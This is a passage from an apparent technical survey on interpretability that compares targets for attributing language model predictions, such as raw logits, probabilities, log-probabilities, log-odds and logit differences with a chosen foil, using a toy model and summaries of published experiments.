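"France" separates Paris from Rome and "the", which together have 11.9% of the probability. "Capital" separates Paris from Lyon and "the", which together have 26.9%. The separation due to "France" is twice as large, but it applies to tokens with less than half as much probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) proves the matching result for Grad-CAM. The heat map for a class's probability is that probability times a weighted sum of the differences between the class's logit map and those of the other classes.

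### Saturation

A gradient describes the effect of a small change, and removing a whole feature gives a different ranking. The log-probability of Paris falls by 0.566 without "France", by 0.380 without "capital" and not at all without "uniform", so "France" ranks first again.

As "France" increases from 0 to 1 with the other features held fixed, the log-probability of Paris rises more and more slowly. At 0, the French cities have half of the probability, and the log-probability of Paris rises at a rate of 1. At 1, the French cities have 88.1%, and the rate has fallen to 0.238. The average rate is 0.566, which equals the effect of removing "France". For "capital", the rate falls only from 0.5 to 0.269, with an average of 0.380. A gradient taken at full strength measures only the final rate, so it misses more than half of the effect of "France".

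This is saturation, which Integrated Gradients was designed to solve. With zeros as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives log-probability scores of 0.566, 0.380 and 0. These equal the removal scores because "France" and "capital" affect the log-probability of Paris independently in this model.

Saturation gets worse as the model becomes more confident. If we separate token $t$ from its rivals, the log-probability gradient becomes

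$$\nabla \ln p_t = (1 - p_t)\left(\nabla z_t - \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{p_j}{1 - p_t} \nabla z_j\right).$$

The bracket compares token $t$ with the average of the other tokens. The factor in front of it approaches zero as $p_t$ approaches 1, so when $p_t$ is 99.99%, each score is a ten-thousandth of the value in the bracket. For the probability, the factor is $p_t(1 - p_t)$, which also approaches zero when the token is very unlikely.

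For a single prediction, this factor is the same for every feature, so it can't change their ranking. It matters when an analyst averages scores over many prompts, because confident predictions then contribute almost nothing to the average. It also matters when gradients become too small to calculate accurately.

Removal methods are less sensitive to the choice between probability and log-probability. If removing one feature lowers the probability of Paris more than removing another does, it also lowers the log-probability more, so both targets rank the features the same way on any one prompt.

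### The arbitrary part of a logit

The raw logit is computed before the softmax, so its gradient has no factor of $1 - p_t$. But attributing the raw logit gives "uniform" as much credit as "capital", even though "uniform" changes no probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) generalize this objection in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*.

Adding the same function $g(x)$ of the input to all of a classifier's logits leaves its predictions, loss and loss gradients unchanged on every input, because softmax is shift-invariant. But it changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g(x)$, and $g$ can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

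In the four-token model, we can change the score of "France" for the Paris logit without changing the prediction for any prompt. If we subtract 2 from every logit whenever "France" is present, its row in the table changes from (2, 2, 0, 0) to (0, 0, −2, −2), and its score falls from 2 to 0. If we subtract 3 instead, the score becomes −1, and "France" seems to count against Paris. The log-probability score is 0.238 in all three versions.

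Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, two training runs could produce networks that behave identically near a given input but have very different logit gradients. One network's gradients might credit a certain pixel far more than another, and the other network's might do the reverse, although neither pixel affects the prediction. Lerma and Lucas present this as a possibility and do not demonstrate it with a pair of trained networks.

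*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) shows a problem with attributing raw logits in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It tests methods that start from the target's value and pass it backwards through the layers, so that the credit always adds up to that value. In GPT-2, the target token's raw logit is about −100, so the scores mostly reflect this arbitrary offset and come out inverted. To correct this, the paper subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary from the token's logit before attributing it.

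Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change this centred logit, and it is still linear in the logits, so it avoids softmax saturation. But like the length of a centred row, it gives every token equal weight, including the thousands that have almost no chance of coming next.

Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet heat maps made from them usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier's logits also act as an implicit model of the data. Under this reading, the gradient of the "dog" logit shows which pixels make the picture more typical of dogs, whereas the gradient of the probability shows which pixels favour "dog" over the alternatives. They tested this on small images from 100 categories by changing the training so that the implicit model fitted the real images better or worse. A better fit made the gradients more structured and better as explanations,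 and a worse fit did the opposite. Logit maps therefore do contain information, but it may be more about what dogs look like than about how the classifier tells them from cats.

Moving to the log-probability only partly removes the problem. In a supplement, Srinivas and Fleuret show that two networks can have very different loss gradients even when their losses are close, because a small but rapid ripple in a function changes its slope a lot and its value hardly at all. Such a ripple must still change the output at least slightly, while the change to the logits leaves the output the same.

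### The case for the raw logit

One good reason researchers still use raw logits is that the probability of a class can rise because the scores of other classes fall, as Simonyan and colleagues argued about generated images. In the four-token model, a fourth feature whose only effect is to lower the Lyon logit by 1 would score 0 for the Paris logit and 0.102 for the log-probability of Paris. The second score equals the probability of Lyon when the feature is present. The feature deserves that credit if the question is why the model chose Paris, since ruling out Lyon contributed to the choice, but the logit is better for finding what in the prompt points to Paris.

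The logit is also a sum of the direct contributions of a language model's components, if we ignore the normalisation that many models apply before the last step. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which uses activation patching to study how language models answer multiple-choice questions, gives this as a reason to use logits, with the same caveat.

Probabilities distort these sums. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. For example, adding 2 takes one token from 0.15% to about 1.1% and another from 14% to about 55%. If several components each add 2 to a logit that starts low, patching them one at a time will make each seem unimportant, although together they could decide the answer. In Heimersheim and Nanda's experience, the raw logit often gives much the same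 results as the log-probability but does not saturate.

Components that work against an answer are also easier to detect with logits than with probabilities. If a wrong option's probability is already close to zero, a component that suppresses the option further barely changes its probability but still lowers its logit. Zhang and Nanda argue that measuring probability can miss harmful components in some settings.

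*Answer, Assemble, Ace* reports both logits and probabilities. The probabilities help distinguish a change specific to the answer from one that affects the whole vocabulary, and they allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which presents a method for attributing logits to components, seems to contradict the claim about harmful components. According to the paper, the method misses heads that suppress the right answer because it stops before the softmax. The two papers may describe different failures. Any method that tracks signs should give a negative score to a component that lowers the chosen token's own logit. But suppressing a rival token has no direct effect on that logit, so an attribution of that logit alone cannot show it. The suppressing heads named in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* lower the right answer's own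 logit, so the method may miss them partly because of how it divides credit.

Experiments do not clearly support either side of the debate. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities in general, partly because the gradient of one token's probability captures a feature's full effect on the loss, whereas an analyst using logits would need the gradient of every logit. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, which take a gradient at a single point and work poorly when it vanishes. For methods that average gradients along a path, they expect probabilities to give more robust results.

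*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports nearly the reverse for image classifiers. Methods in the Grad-CAM family did better when they explained probabilities, and path methods did better when they explained logits. Plain gradient methods did not consistently favor either. A backdoor is a pattern planted in the training images so that the model responds to it in a known way, and results on such models may not carry over to ordinary ones. Still, no rule of the form "use logits with this method" is safe, because the findings conflict.

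### Log-odds

A fourth quantity keeps some advantages of both sides. The log-odds of a token is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of everything else:

$$\ln \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t} = z_t - \ln \sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j}.$$

It is shift-invariant, and its gradient is the bracket from the saturation formula without the factor $1 - p_t$:

$$\nabla \ln \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t} = \frac{\nabla \ln p_t}{1 - p_t}.$$

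*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues for log-odds using the example of a token whose probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. With the other logits fixed, the token's logit must rise by 9.22, which is a large change inside the model, but its probability and log-probability barely change.

| Change in the token's probability | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
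|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 99.9999% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.22 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 1% to 0.0001% | −0.01 | −9.21 | −9.22 |

Wang and colleagues also prove that raising one token's logit by $c$, with the others fixed, raises that token's log-odds by exactly $c$. Unlike the logit, log-odds does not change when all logits shift by the same amount.

Under Bayes's rule, each independent piece of evidence adds a term to the log-odds of a belief. Wang and colleagues used this property to study how Llama 2 obeys an instruction not to say the correct answer to a factual question. They split the model into 1,057 components and scored each by how much the log-odds of the correct answer changed when they swapped in its activation from a prompt that forbade that answer. Swapping the top 35 suppressed the answer as strongly as the instruction did.

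If the components were independent, their separate scores would add up to their joint effect. When Wang and colleagues swapped only a few components, the sum was close to the joint effect, but when they swapped more, the joint effect was larger. Treating the scores as additive is therefore an approximation, even with the target best suited to it.

Log-odds does not completely fix saturation either. It restores the overall size of the scores when the model is confident, but a gradient at the full prompt still compares Paris only with the rivals that are left. At the full prompt, the log-odds gradients for Paris are 0.670 for "France", 0.755 for "capital" and 0 for "uniform". These are larger than the log-probability gradients but in the same order, because dividing by $1 - p_t$ rescales all the features equally. Removing each feature instead gives 1.144, 0.832 and 0, which ranks "France" first.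 The gradient ranks it below "capital" because, once "France" is at full strength, the main remaining rival is Lyon, and "France" raises Lyon just as much as Paris.

The common factor does affect rankings when an attribution combines many predictions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* for the related problem of finding which training documents a model learned a fact from. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. The methods they tested compare the gradient of the loss on a question with the gradient of the loss on each document. A document's loss combines the log-probabilities of all its tokens. After training, the model assigns high probability to the tokens that state the fact, so their gradients are close to zero and the gradients from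 the rest of the text dominate.

Replacing log-probability with log-odds restores the contribution of those tokens. In one test, Yu and colleagues used training data that contained 50 supporting documents for each fact, along with irrelevant documents phrased like the questions. They ranked the documents by the plain product of the gradients and measured what share of the 50 supporting documents appeared in the top 50.

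| Tokens used to score a document | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Ten highest-scoring tokens | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Log-odds also helped on an existing benchmark with ordinary facts, where Yu and colleagues checked the rankings by retraining. It improved all three methods they tried, by a factor of up to 4.9. This is strong evidence for using log-odds when searching for training documents, where each score mixes confident and unconfident predictions. It is little evidence for using log-odds to find which words in a prompt explain a single prediction, because the factor $1 - p_t$ is then the same for every word.

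### How far the rankings move in a language model

The four-token model shows that the ranking can change, but not how much it changes in practice. Nguyen measured this on OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that uses about one billion of them for each token. The model answered 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset, in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen ranked the prompt's tokens with Integrated Gradients, using zeros as the baseline, and changed only the target. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

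| Targets compared | Rank correlation | Shared tokens in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

These differences are large, since even in the best case two of the top five tokens change on average. Nguyen also ran a test that kept the logit as the target but stopped the model's own generated words from receiving credit. The resulting ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the original, so changing the target mattered about as much as changing which words could receive credit.

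Surprisingly, the lowest correlation is between log-probability and probability. At a single point, the probability gradient is the log-probability gradient multiplied by $p_t$, so with gradient times input the two rankings must be identical. The difference can only come from the path that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline to the prompt.

At each step of the path, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the token's probability at that step. If the token is very unlikely near the baseline, the early steps therefore contribute almost nothing to an attribution of the probability. Suppose that one word alone raises a token's probability from 1% to 10% in the first half of the path, and another word alone raises it from 10% to 90% in the second half. In log-probability, the first word gets 2.30, slightly more than the second word's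 2.20. In probability, the first word gets 0.09 and the second gets 0.80, almost nine times as much.

Lerma and Lucas saw the same pattern in an image example. Their heat maps for probability and log-probability looked almost the same with two versions of Grad-CAM, which use the gradient at one point. The maps differed visibly with RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients along a path.

In the four-token model, the path matters much less. Integrated Gradients attributes 0.566 to "France" and 0.380 to "capital" for log-probability, and 0.230 and 0.164 for probability. The order is the same and the proportions are similar because the probability of "Paris" rises only from 25% to 64% along the path.

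Some of the disagreement in Nguyen's experiment may be numerical error. OLMoE consists partly of small subnetworks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. As the input moves along the path, the router can switch experts abruptly, which makes the output jump in a way that the gradients don't reflect. Nguyen checked completeness on 60 of the questions by measuring the gap between the sum of the scores for the logit and the actual change in the logit. The median gap was 56% of the change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 steps and 47% with 200. With 200 steps, keeping the choice of experts fixed reduced the median gap to 17%. The calculations also used a 16-bit number format, which keeps only two or three significant digits.

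Nguyen does not state how many steps the comparison of targets used. A simple control would be to compute the ranking for one target twice, with different numbers of steps, and correlate the two. If that correlation were also near 0.5, the figures in the table would be weak evidence about the targets. The rankings did beat random orderings for 91% of the predicted tokens in a deletion test, but they could still be too unstable for the correlation of 0.47 to measure the target's effect.

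A difference of this size would be enough to confuse comparisons between methods, and published comparisons do mix targets. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, used attribution scores to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. They used the next word's raw logit as the target for three gradient-based methods, but the next word's probability when they removed words. Two of the gradient-based methods predicted brain activity better than removal did, and this gap could come from the method, the target or both. The target can't account for all of the results, because the third gradient-based method, Integrated Gradients, also explained the logit and did worse than the other two.

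## One token against another: logit differences

Log-odds compares a token with all of its rivals together. An analyst can also compare it with a single rival, which researchers call the foil. To explain why the model favours Paris over Lyon, the analyst targets the logit difference, which is the logit of Paris minus the logit of Lyon. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) traces the idea to the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Lipton, who held that we explain why one thing happened rather than another, and that the foil determines what counts as an answer.

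For a token $t$ and a foil $f$,

$$z_t - z_f = \ln p_t - \ln p_f.$$

Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels the softmax total and leaves the difference between their logits. Any constant added to every logit also cancels, so a logit difference is shift-invariant, as a log-probability is. Unlike a log-probability, it is also linear in the logits and does not saturate.

In the four-token model, the scores for three foils are as follows, whichever method we use.

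| Target | "France" | "capital" | "uniform" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris minus Lyon | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris minus Rome | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris minus "the" | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The "capital" feature fully explains why "Paris" has a higher logit than "Lyon", and the "France" feature fully explains why it has a higher logit than "Rome". Both explanations are correct, but they share no features. A logit difference uses only the comparison with one chosen foil, whereas the log-probability gradient combines the comparisons with all rival tokens, weighting each by the rival's probability.

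*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) uses a short biography of a dentist to make the same point about classifiers. One can ask why the model chose "dentist" rather than "accountant", or why it chose "dentist" rather than "surgeon". Any sign of medical work would answer the first question but help little with the second.

### What the subtraction removes

A feature that raises both tokens' logits equally gets no credit. This is desirable for "uniform", but "France" also gets zero when the foil is Lyon. Removing "France" cuts the probability of Paris from 64% to 37% and that of Lyon in the same proportion, so the difference between their logits stays at 1.

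The logit difference also doesn't depend on the logits of the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose a patch damages the model and lowers the logits of Paris and Lyon by 10 each. Rome now has 73% of the probability and "the" has 27%. Paris and Lyon have almost none, but the difference between their logits is still 1.

*Test, then Route* (2026), which uses activation patching to study how language models follow conditional rules in a prompt, includes a safeguard against this. The model answers A or B, and a patch counts as flipping the answer only if A and B together keep at least 30% of the probability. The paper also reports a graded score based on the logit difference. The 30% rule does not apply to that score, so a patch that moved most of the probability to other tokens could still score fairly high.

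A change in the logit difference doesn't show how much each token's log-probability changed. When we remove "capital", the difference between Paris and Lyon falls by 1. The log-probability of Paris falls by 0.380 and that of Lyon rises by 0.620, so Lyon accounts for most of the change. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports all three quantities for patches on 160 pairs of prompts in Qwen3-4B. Reporting all three is easy because one forward pass gives both log-probabilities, and subtracting them gives the logit difference.

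### Model components that work against the answer

The best-known experimental case for logit differences comes from activation patching. Zhang and Nanda compared them with probability and KL divergence on several tasks, mostly in versions of GPT-2. In one task, indirect object identification, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and "John" is the natural foil.

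Kevin Wang and colleagues had already described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). It consists of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads copy the right name to the output. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer and position within it), lower the right name's logit and so hurt performance.

Zhang and Nanda checked which heads they could detect with each target. In the main experiment, they corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then restored the clean activation of one head at a time and averaged the effect over 500 prompts. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across all heads. They repeated the experiment with random noise in place of a new name, and again with different words corrupted.

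| Words corrupted | Corruption | Harmful heads found by probability | By logit difference | By KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | other name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Second "John" | noise | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | random names | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | noise | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

In the first experiment, head 11.10 was not detected using probability because the probability of "Mary" was already close to zero. After the replacement, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" an average probability of 0.03. Restoring a harmful head can only lower this to zero, so no effect can be below −0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which put the detection threshold at −0.027. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022. To cross the threshold, it would have had to lower the probability of "Mary" to about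 0.003.

Adding noise to the same word leaves "Mary" with a probability of 0.13, and both heads then pass the threshold. In a further test, Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones. The probability of "Mary" then started at 0.0005, and both harmful heads were detectable by logit difference but not by probability.

The floor is a good reason to avoid probability, but it does not by itself justify subtracting a foil, because the logit and the log-probability of "Mary" have no floor either. Zhang and Nanda did not test those two as targets. They argue for subtracting the foil with a thought experiment. A head that raises the logits of all names equally would look important if the target were the logit of "Mary" alone. Such a head helps the model produce a name but does not affect which name, and subtracting the logit of "John" cancels its contribution.

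Two other details qualify the result. In the first experiment, Zhang and Nanda detected the same five helpful heads with all three targets, so the choice of target changed the status of only one head. Wang and colleagues had also used the logit difference to find their circuit, so judging targets by agreement with that circuit somewhat favours the logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda found a similar pattern in a small four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions, where the task is to supply the name of the next parameter. When they swapped that name for another word, two heads stood out at the end of the prompt under every target. Earlier work had identified both as heads that move the name into place. With the logit difference as the target, two more heads stood out there, and three stood out at the position of the name itself, where none did with probability or KL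 divergence. The experiment was not designed to settle whether the extra heads belong to the mechanism.

The choice of target mattered more for a question about where models store facts. Kevin Meng and colleagues had proposed that GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, recalls a fact while processing the last token of the fact's subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda tested 145 pairs of prompts with different answers. They restored five feed-forward layers at a time; these layers process each token separately. They then divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

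| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced, the last token appears more than four times as important as the middle tokens if measured by probability, but nearly equal to them if measured by logit difference. When noise is used instead, the middle tokens appear more important by logit difference.

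The gap probably arises partly because probability is a nonlinear function of the logits. If the right answer starts at 1% and the other logits stay fixed, a patch that raises its logit by 1 adds 1.7 percentage points, while one that raises it by 4 adds 34.5, about 21 times as much. A peak therefore looks sharper in probability than in logits. Zhang and Nanda do not determine where the model recalls the fact, but a claim that recall happens in one place is much weaker if it depends on measuring probability.

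Comparisons between two answers are still prone to such distortions if they use probabilities. In work on arithmetic, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues used a target that averages the relative gain in the right answer's probability and the relative loss in the wrong one's. When Zhang and Nanda applied it to GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, it gave an extremely sharp peak. The relative gain is divided by the right answer's probability in the corrupted run, which is usually tiny after a token replacement, so small absolute differences between layers became enormous.

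Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, and it has become the usual choice. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs the "canonical" statistic for circuits of this kind. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compares the logit difference with a version of KL divergence in a study of how adding a vector to a model's activations makes it refuse requests. The two targets performed similarly, even though a refusal can begin in many ways and a comparison of two tokens might well have missed part of the effect. The paper kept the logit difference partly because it was better established.

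### Which words decide between two tokens

When the attribution is to words in a prompt, a foil solves a different problem, which is that an explanation of a single token often gives most of the credit to the word just before it. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input gives the highest score to "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it would support "crying" or "walking" just as well.

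With "crying" as the foil, the credit moves to "dog". With "walking" as the foil, it moves to "stop", a word that makes an unwanted activity more likely. The requirement for "-ing" cancels in both cases.

Yin and Neubig adapted three attribution methods. For gradient times input and for removal, the contrastive score is simply the ordinary score for the target token minus the ordinary score for the foil. A third method scores each word by the length of its gradient vector, and there the analyst must subtract the gradients before measuring the length:

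$$S_i = \| \nabla_{x_i} (z_t - z_f) \|_1.$$

The subscript means the length is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Subtracting two lengths would give a different answer, since gradients of equal length can point in opposite directions.

They tested the scores on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. In "Katherine can't help herself", the foil is "himself" and the word that decides between them is "Katherine". The test measures how near the top of the ranking the deciding word comes. Its score is the average of one divided by the word's rank, so it is 1 if the word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For gradient times input on GPT-2, some of the results were:

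| Deciding word | Average distance in tokens | Random scores | Ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name that fixes "herself" or "himself" | 2.9 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Subject of a verb, with another noun in between | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| "This" or "these" before an adjective and noun | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| "This" or "these" directly before a noun | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

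When the deciding word was some distance away, contrastive scores did better than ordinary scores, which often did worse than random ones. Ordinary gradient times input did better in the last row, with a nearly perfect 0.98, but a method that favours the preceding word will always succeed when that word is the right one.

Still, the contrastive scores should have passed this test too, because only the word "this" decides between "mouse" and "mice". With the removal method on GPT-2, the contrast lowered the score for such sentences from 0.60 to 0.36, below the random baseline. On GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, it raised the score from 0.54 to 0.81. So subtracting a foil doesn't guarantee that a given method will find the evidence, even in a simple sentence.

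The test is also limited because it assumes that the model relies on the word that matters under the rules of grammar, when the model might use some other clue.

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the explanations help people. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt and two candidate words and guessed which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They made 4,000 guesses, some with no explanation and the rest with one of four kinds of explanation.

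| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient times input, ordinary | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Removal, ordinary | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Removal, contrastive | 64.6% | 64.9% |

The contrast added about 1.5 percentage points to accuracy, with a p-value of 0.050, the usual threshold for significance. In Yin and Neubig's statistical model, which adjusts for the student and the word pair, the gain appears in the cases where GPT-2 had chosen the right word. This is hard to reconcile with the raw averages, which show the gain in the cases where GPT-2 was wrong.

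The students' ratings favoured the contrast more clearly, at least for removal. But the task was to choose between two words, which suits an explanation that compares those same words, so this is weak evidence that contrastive explanations help people understand a model in general.

Translation gives a more persuasive example of what a foil can reveal. A model translating "You cannot bring your dog here" into French has written "Vous ne pouvez pas amener" and continues with "votre", the formal word for "your". In an ordinary explanation of "votre", only English words receive credit. When the informal "ton" is the foil, "Vous" and "pouvez", which set the formal tone, also receive credit.

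Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, also explained logit differences, as Yin and Neubig did, but with a different method, ALTI-Logit. It traces the logit difference back through the attention layers. At each layer, it splits the attention output into one part for each earlier position and calculates how many logits each part adds. The vector at a position already mixes information from several words, so the method estimates how much comes from each word and divides the position's logits in the same proportions. If two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits, and a word makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, the word receives 5 + 1 = 6 logits.

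ALTI-Logit calculates these numbers for the target token and the foil and subtracts them. The scores do not include what the feed-forward layers add directly, so they don't sum to the full logit difference.

For "A report about the Impressionists has", with "have" as the foil, ALTI-Logit credits "report", the singular subject. The attributions from the three methods that Yin and Neubig adapted match neither the grammar nor one another. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where all the methods explained the same logit difference, ALTI-Logit always ranked the deciding name first, for a score of 1. Removal scored 0.87. Gradient times input scored 0.11, well below the 0.25 that random scores achieve.

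ALTI-Logit did not score highest on every type of sentence. Where the deciding word is "even", it scored 0.42, compared with 0.79 for gradient length and 0.60 for random scores. Because Ferrando and colleagues compared only contrastive methods, their results can help us choose how to divide a logit difference, but not whether to use one.

They also used the contrast to find what individual parts of the feed-forward layers do. In GPT-2 small, one part raises the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that", so that "William described this" leads to "movie" rather than "movies". Another does the reverse after "these" or "those". Comparing "movie" with "movies" suits this search because the two words share a meaning, so whatever supports the topic of films largely cancels.

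### When a foil makes little difference

The strongest evidence against the need for a foil comes from text classifiers. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compares explanations of the predicted label's logit with explanations of that logit minus a foil's logit. It tests three families of models in three sizes each. For RoBERTa, a model that reads text but does not generate it, the two explanations' scores had a correlation above 0.99 on two sentiment datasets with positive and negative labels.

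We should expect this with two labels. If training makes each logit the negative of the other, the logit difference is twice the logit of the predicted label, so every ranking stays the same.

The results with more labels are more informative. One dataset had biographies from five medical occupations, and another had descriptions of animals from eight groups. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the three sizes.

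| Model | Occupations | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

The foil makes little difference for RoBERTa but a good deal for T5. Eberle and colleagues gave RoBERTa and GPT-2 a separate output for each label, but T5 writes the label as text, so its logits cover a whole vocabulary. A word can raise the logit of "nurse" in T5 because it makes a noun, or an occupation, more likely, and subtracting the logit of a foil such as "surgeon" cancels that part of the effect. A classifier with five outputs has less of this shared evidence to cancel. The three models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Eberle and colleagues also conclude, however, that contrastive explanations are particularly useful for generative models.

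For RoBERTa, the two kinds of explanation were more similar when the model was more certain of the label. The foil mattered most when the model was less certain, and these are often the cases an analyst wants to understand.

Eberle and colleagues also tested a common argument for contrastive explanations, that people naturally explain things contrastively. They asked annotators to mark the words in 100 biographies that showed why the person was, for instance, a nurse, or why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. Annotators marked four words on average when the question included a foil and eight when it didn't. But the models' contrastive explanations matched the annotators' choices no better than the ordinary ones did, whichever question the annotators had answered. These results give little support to the claim that contrastive explanations of language models resemble human ones,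 so the case for using a foil has to rest on what the subtraction cancels.

### Choosing the foil

Some tasks determine the foil. In a grammatical test, the foil is the ungrammatical form, and in a patching experiment that replaces a name, it is the answer to the corrupted prompt. Corrupting the prompt with noise doesn't create a new right answer, so Zhang and Nanda had to take the foil from the version with a replaced name. For ordinary text, the analyst has to choose a foil from the whole vocabulary.

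However, many foils lead to similar explanations. Yin and Neubig took the ten most frequent words in each part of speech as targets and compared them with 10,000 foils, using 500 sentences for each target. They then grouped foils that gave similar scores. With "he" as the target, one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other feminine forms. With "black" as the target, colours formed one group and words such as "Asian" and "Italian" formed another.

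An analyst who wants to know why GPT-2 wrote "black" can therefore compare it with either "red" or "green" without much worry, but comparing it with "Italian" instead changes the question. The groups depend on the target token and would have to be recomputed for each new one.

The runner-up is a convenient default foil, but it can change during an experiment. In the four-token model, Lyon is the runner-up to Paris. If we remove "France", Rome overtakes Lyon and ties with Paris. Paris's lead over the runner-up falls from 1 to 0, so "France" gets a removal score of 1, the same as "capital". With Lyon fixed as the foil, "France" gets 0. A gradient at the full prompt also gives "France" 0, because it depends only on Paris's lead over the current runner-up, Lyon.

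*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), which studies models built from many small expert networks, fixes both tokens in advance because switching foils partway would put a kink in the logit difference that has nothing to do with the experts. The target token is the reference answer, and the foil is the highest-scoring other token among a set of candidates in the unmodified run. The lead over whichever other token scores highest is still a sensible quantity to explain for someone who wants to know whether the model would change its answer, but it mixes several comparisons into one score.

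Fixing the tokens also makes it possible to study a model that answers incorrectly, since the difference is well defined whatever the model prefers. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies contrastive attribution to such failures in the Qwen3 models. Its target token is the wrong token that the model produced, and its foil is a token that would have led to a better continuation. It selects the foil in order of preference:

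1. Take the highest-ranked suitable token among the model's own top ten.
2. If there is none, take the highest-ranked suitable token among the top ten of a larger model in the same family, such as Qwen3-8B for Qwen3-4B.
3. If that fails too, work out a suitable token by hand, and prefer the one that the original model ranks highest.

Preferring the highest-ranked token makes the choice less arbitrary. Suppose the four-token model had answered "Lyon". Both "Paris" and "the", as the start of "the city of Paris", could lead to a correct answer. "Lyon" minus "Paris" gives scores of (0, −1, 0), and "Lyon" minus "the" gives (2, 0, 0). The rule selects "Paris", which suggests investigating the weakness of "capital".

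Someone must still judge which tokens are suitable, and the later steps can produce a foil that the original model gave a very low probability. The attribution scores then explain why the model's mistake had a higher logit than the foil. This may help diagnose missing knowledge, but it doesn't explain why a model chose one token over a close competitor.

Logit differences are harder to use when answers are longer than one token. *Beyond Patching* follows the usual practice of comparing only the first tokens of the two answers. If the answers were "South Korea" and "South Africa" and both began with the token "South", the difference would be zero in every run, and no component could receive any credit.

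An analyst can also avoid choosing a foil token by comparing two prompts. *Contrastive Projection* subtracts a model's internal vectors for "The cold dog was" from those for "The hot dog was" and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. This gives food words such as "fried" and "crispy" from layer 8 on, while subtracting in the opposite order gives words for animals. Multiplying the vectors for either prompt alone by the same matrix gives mostly common function words at every layer.

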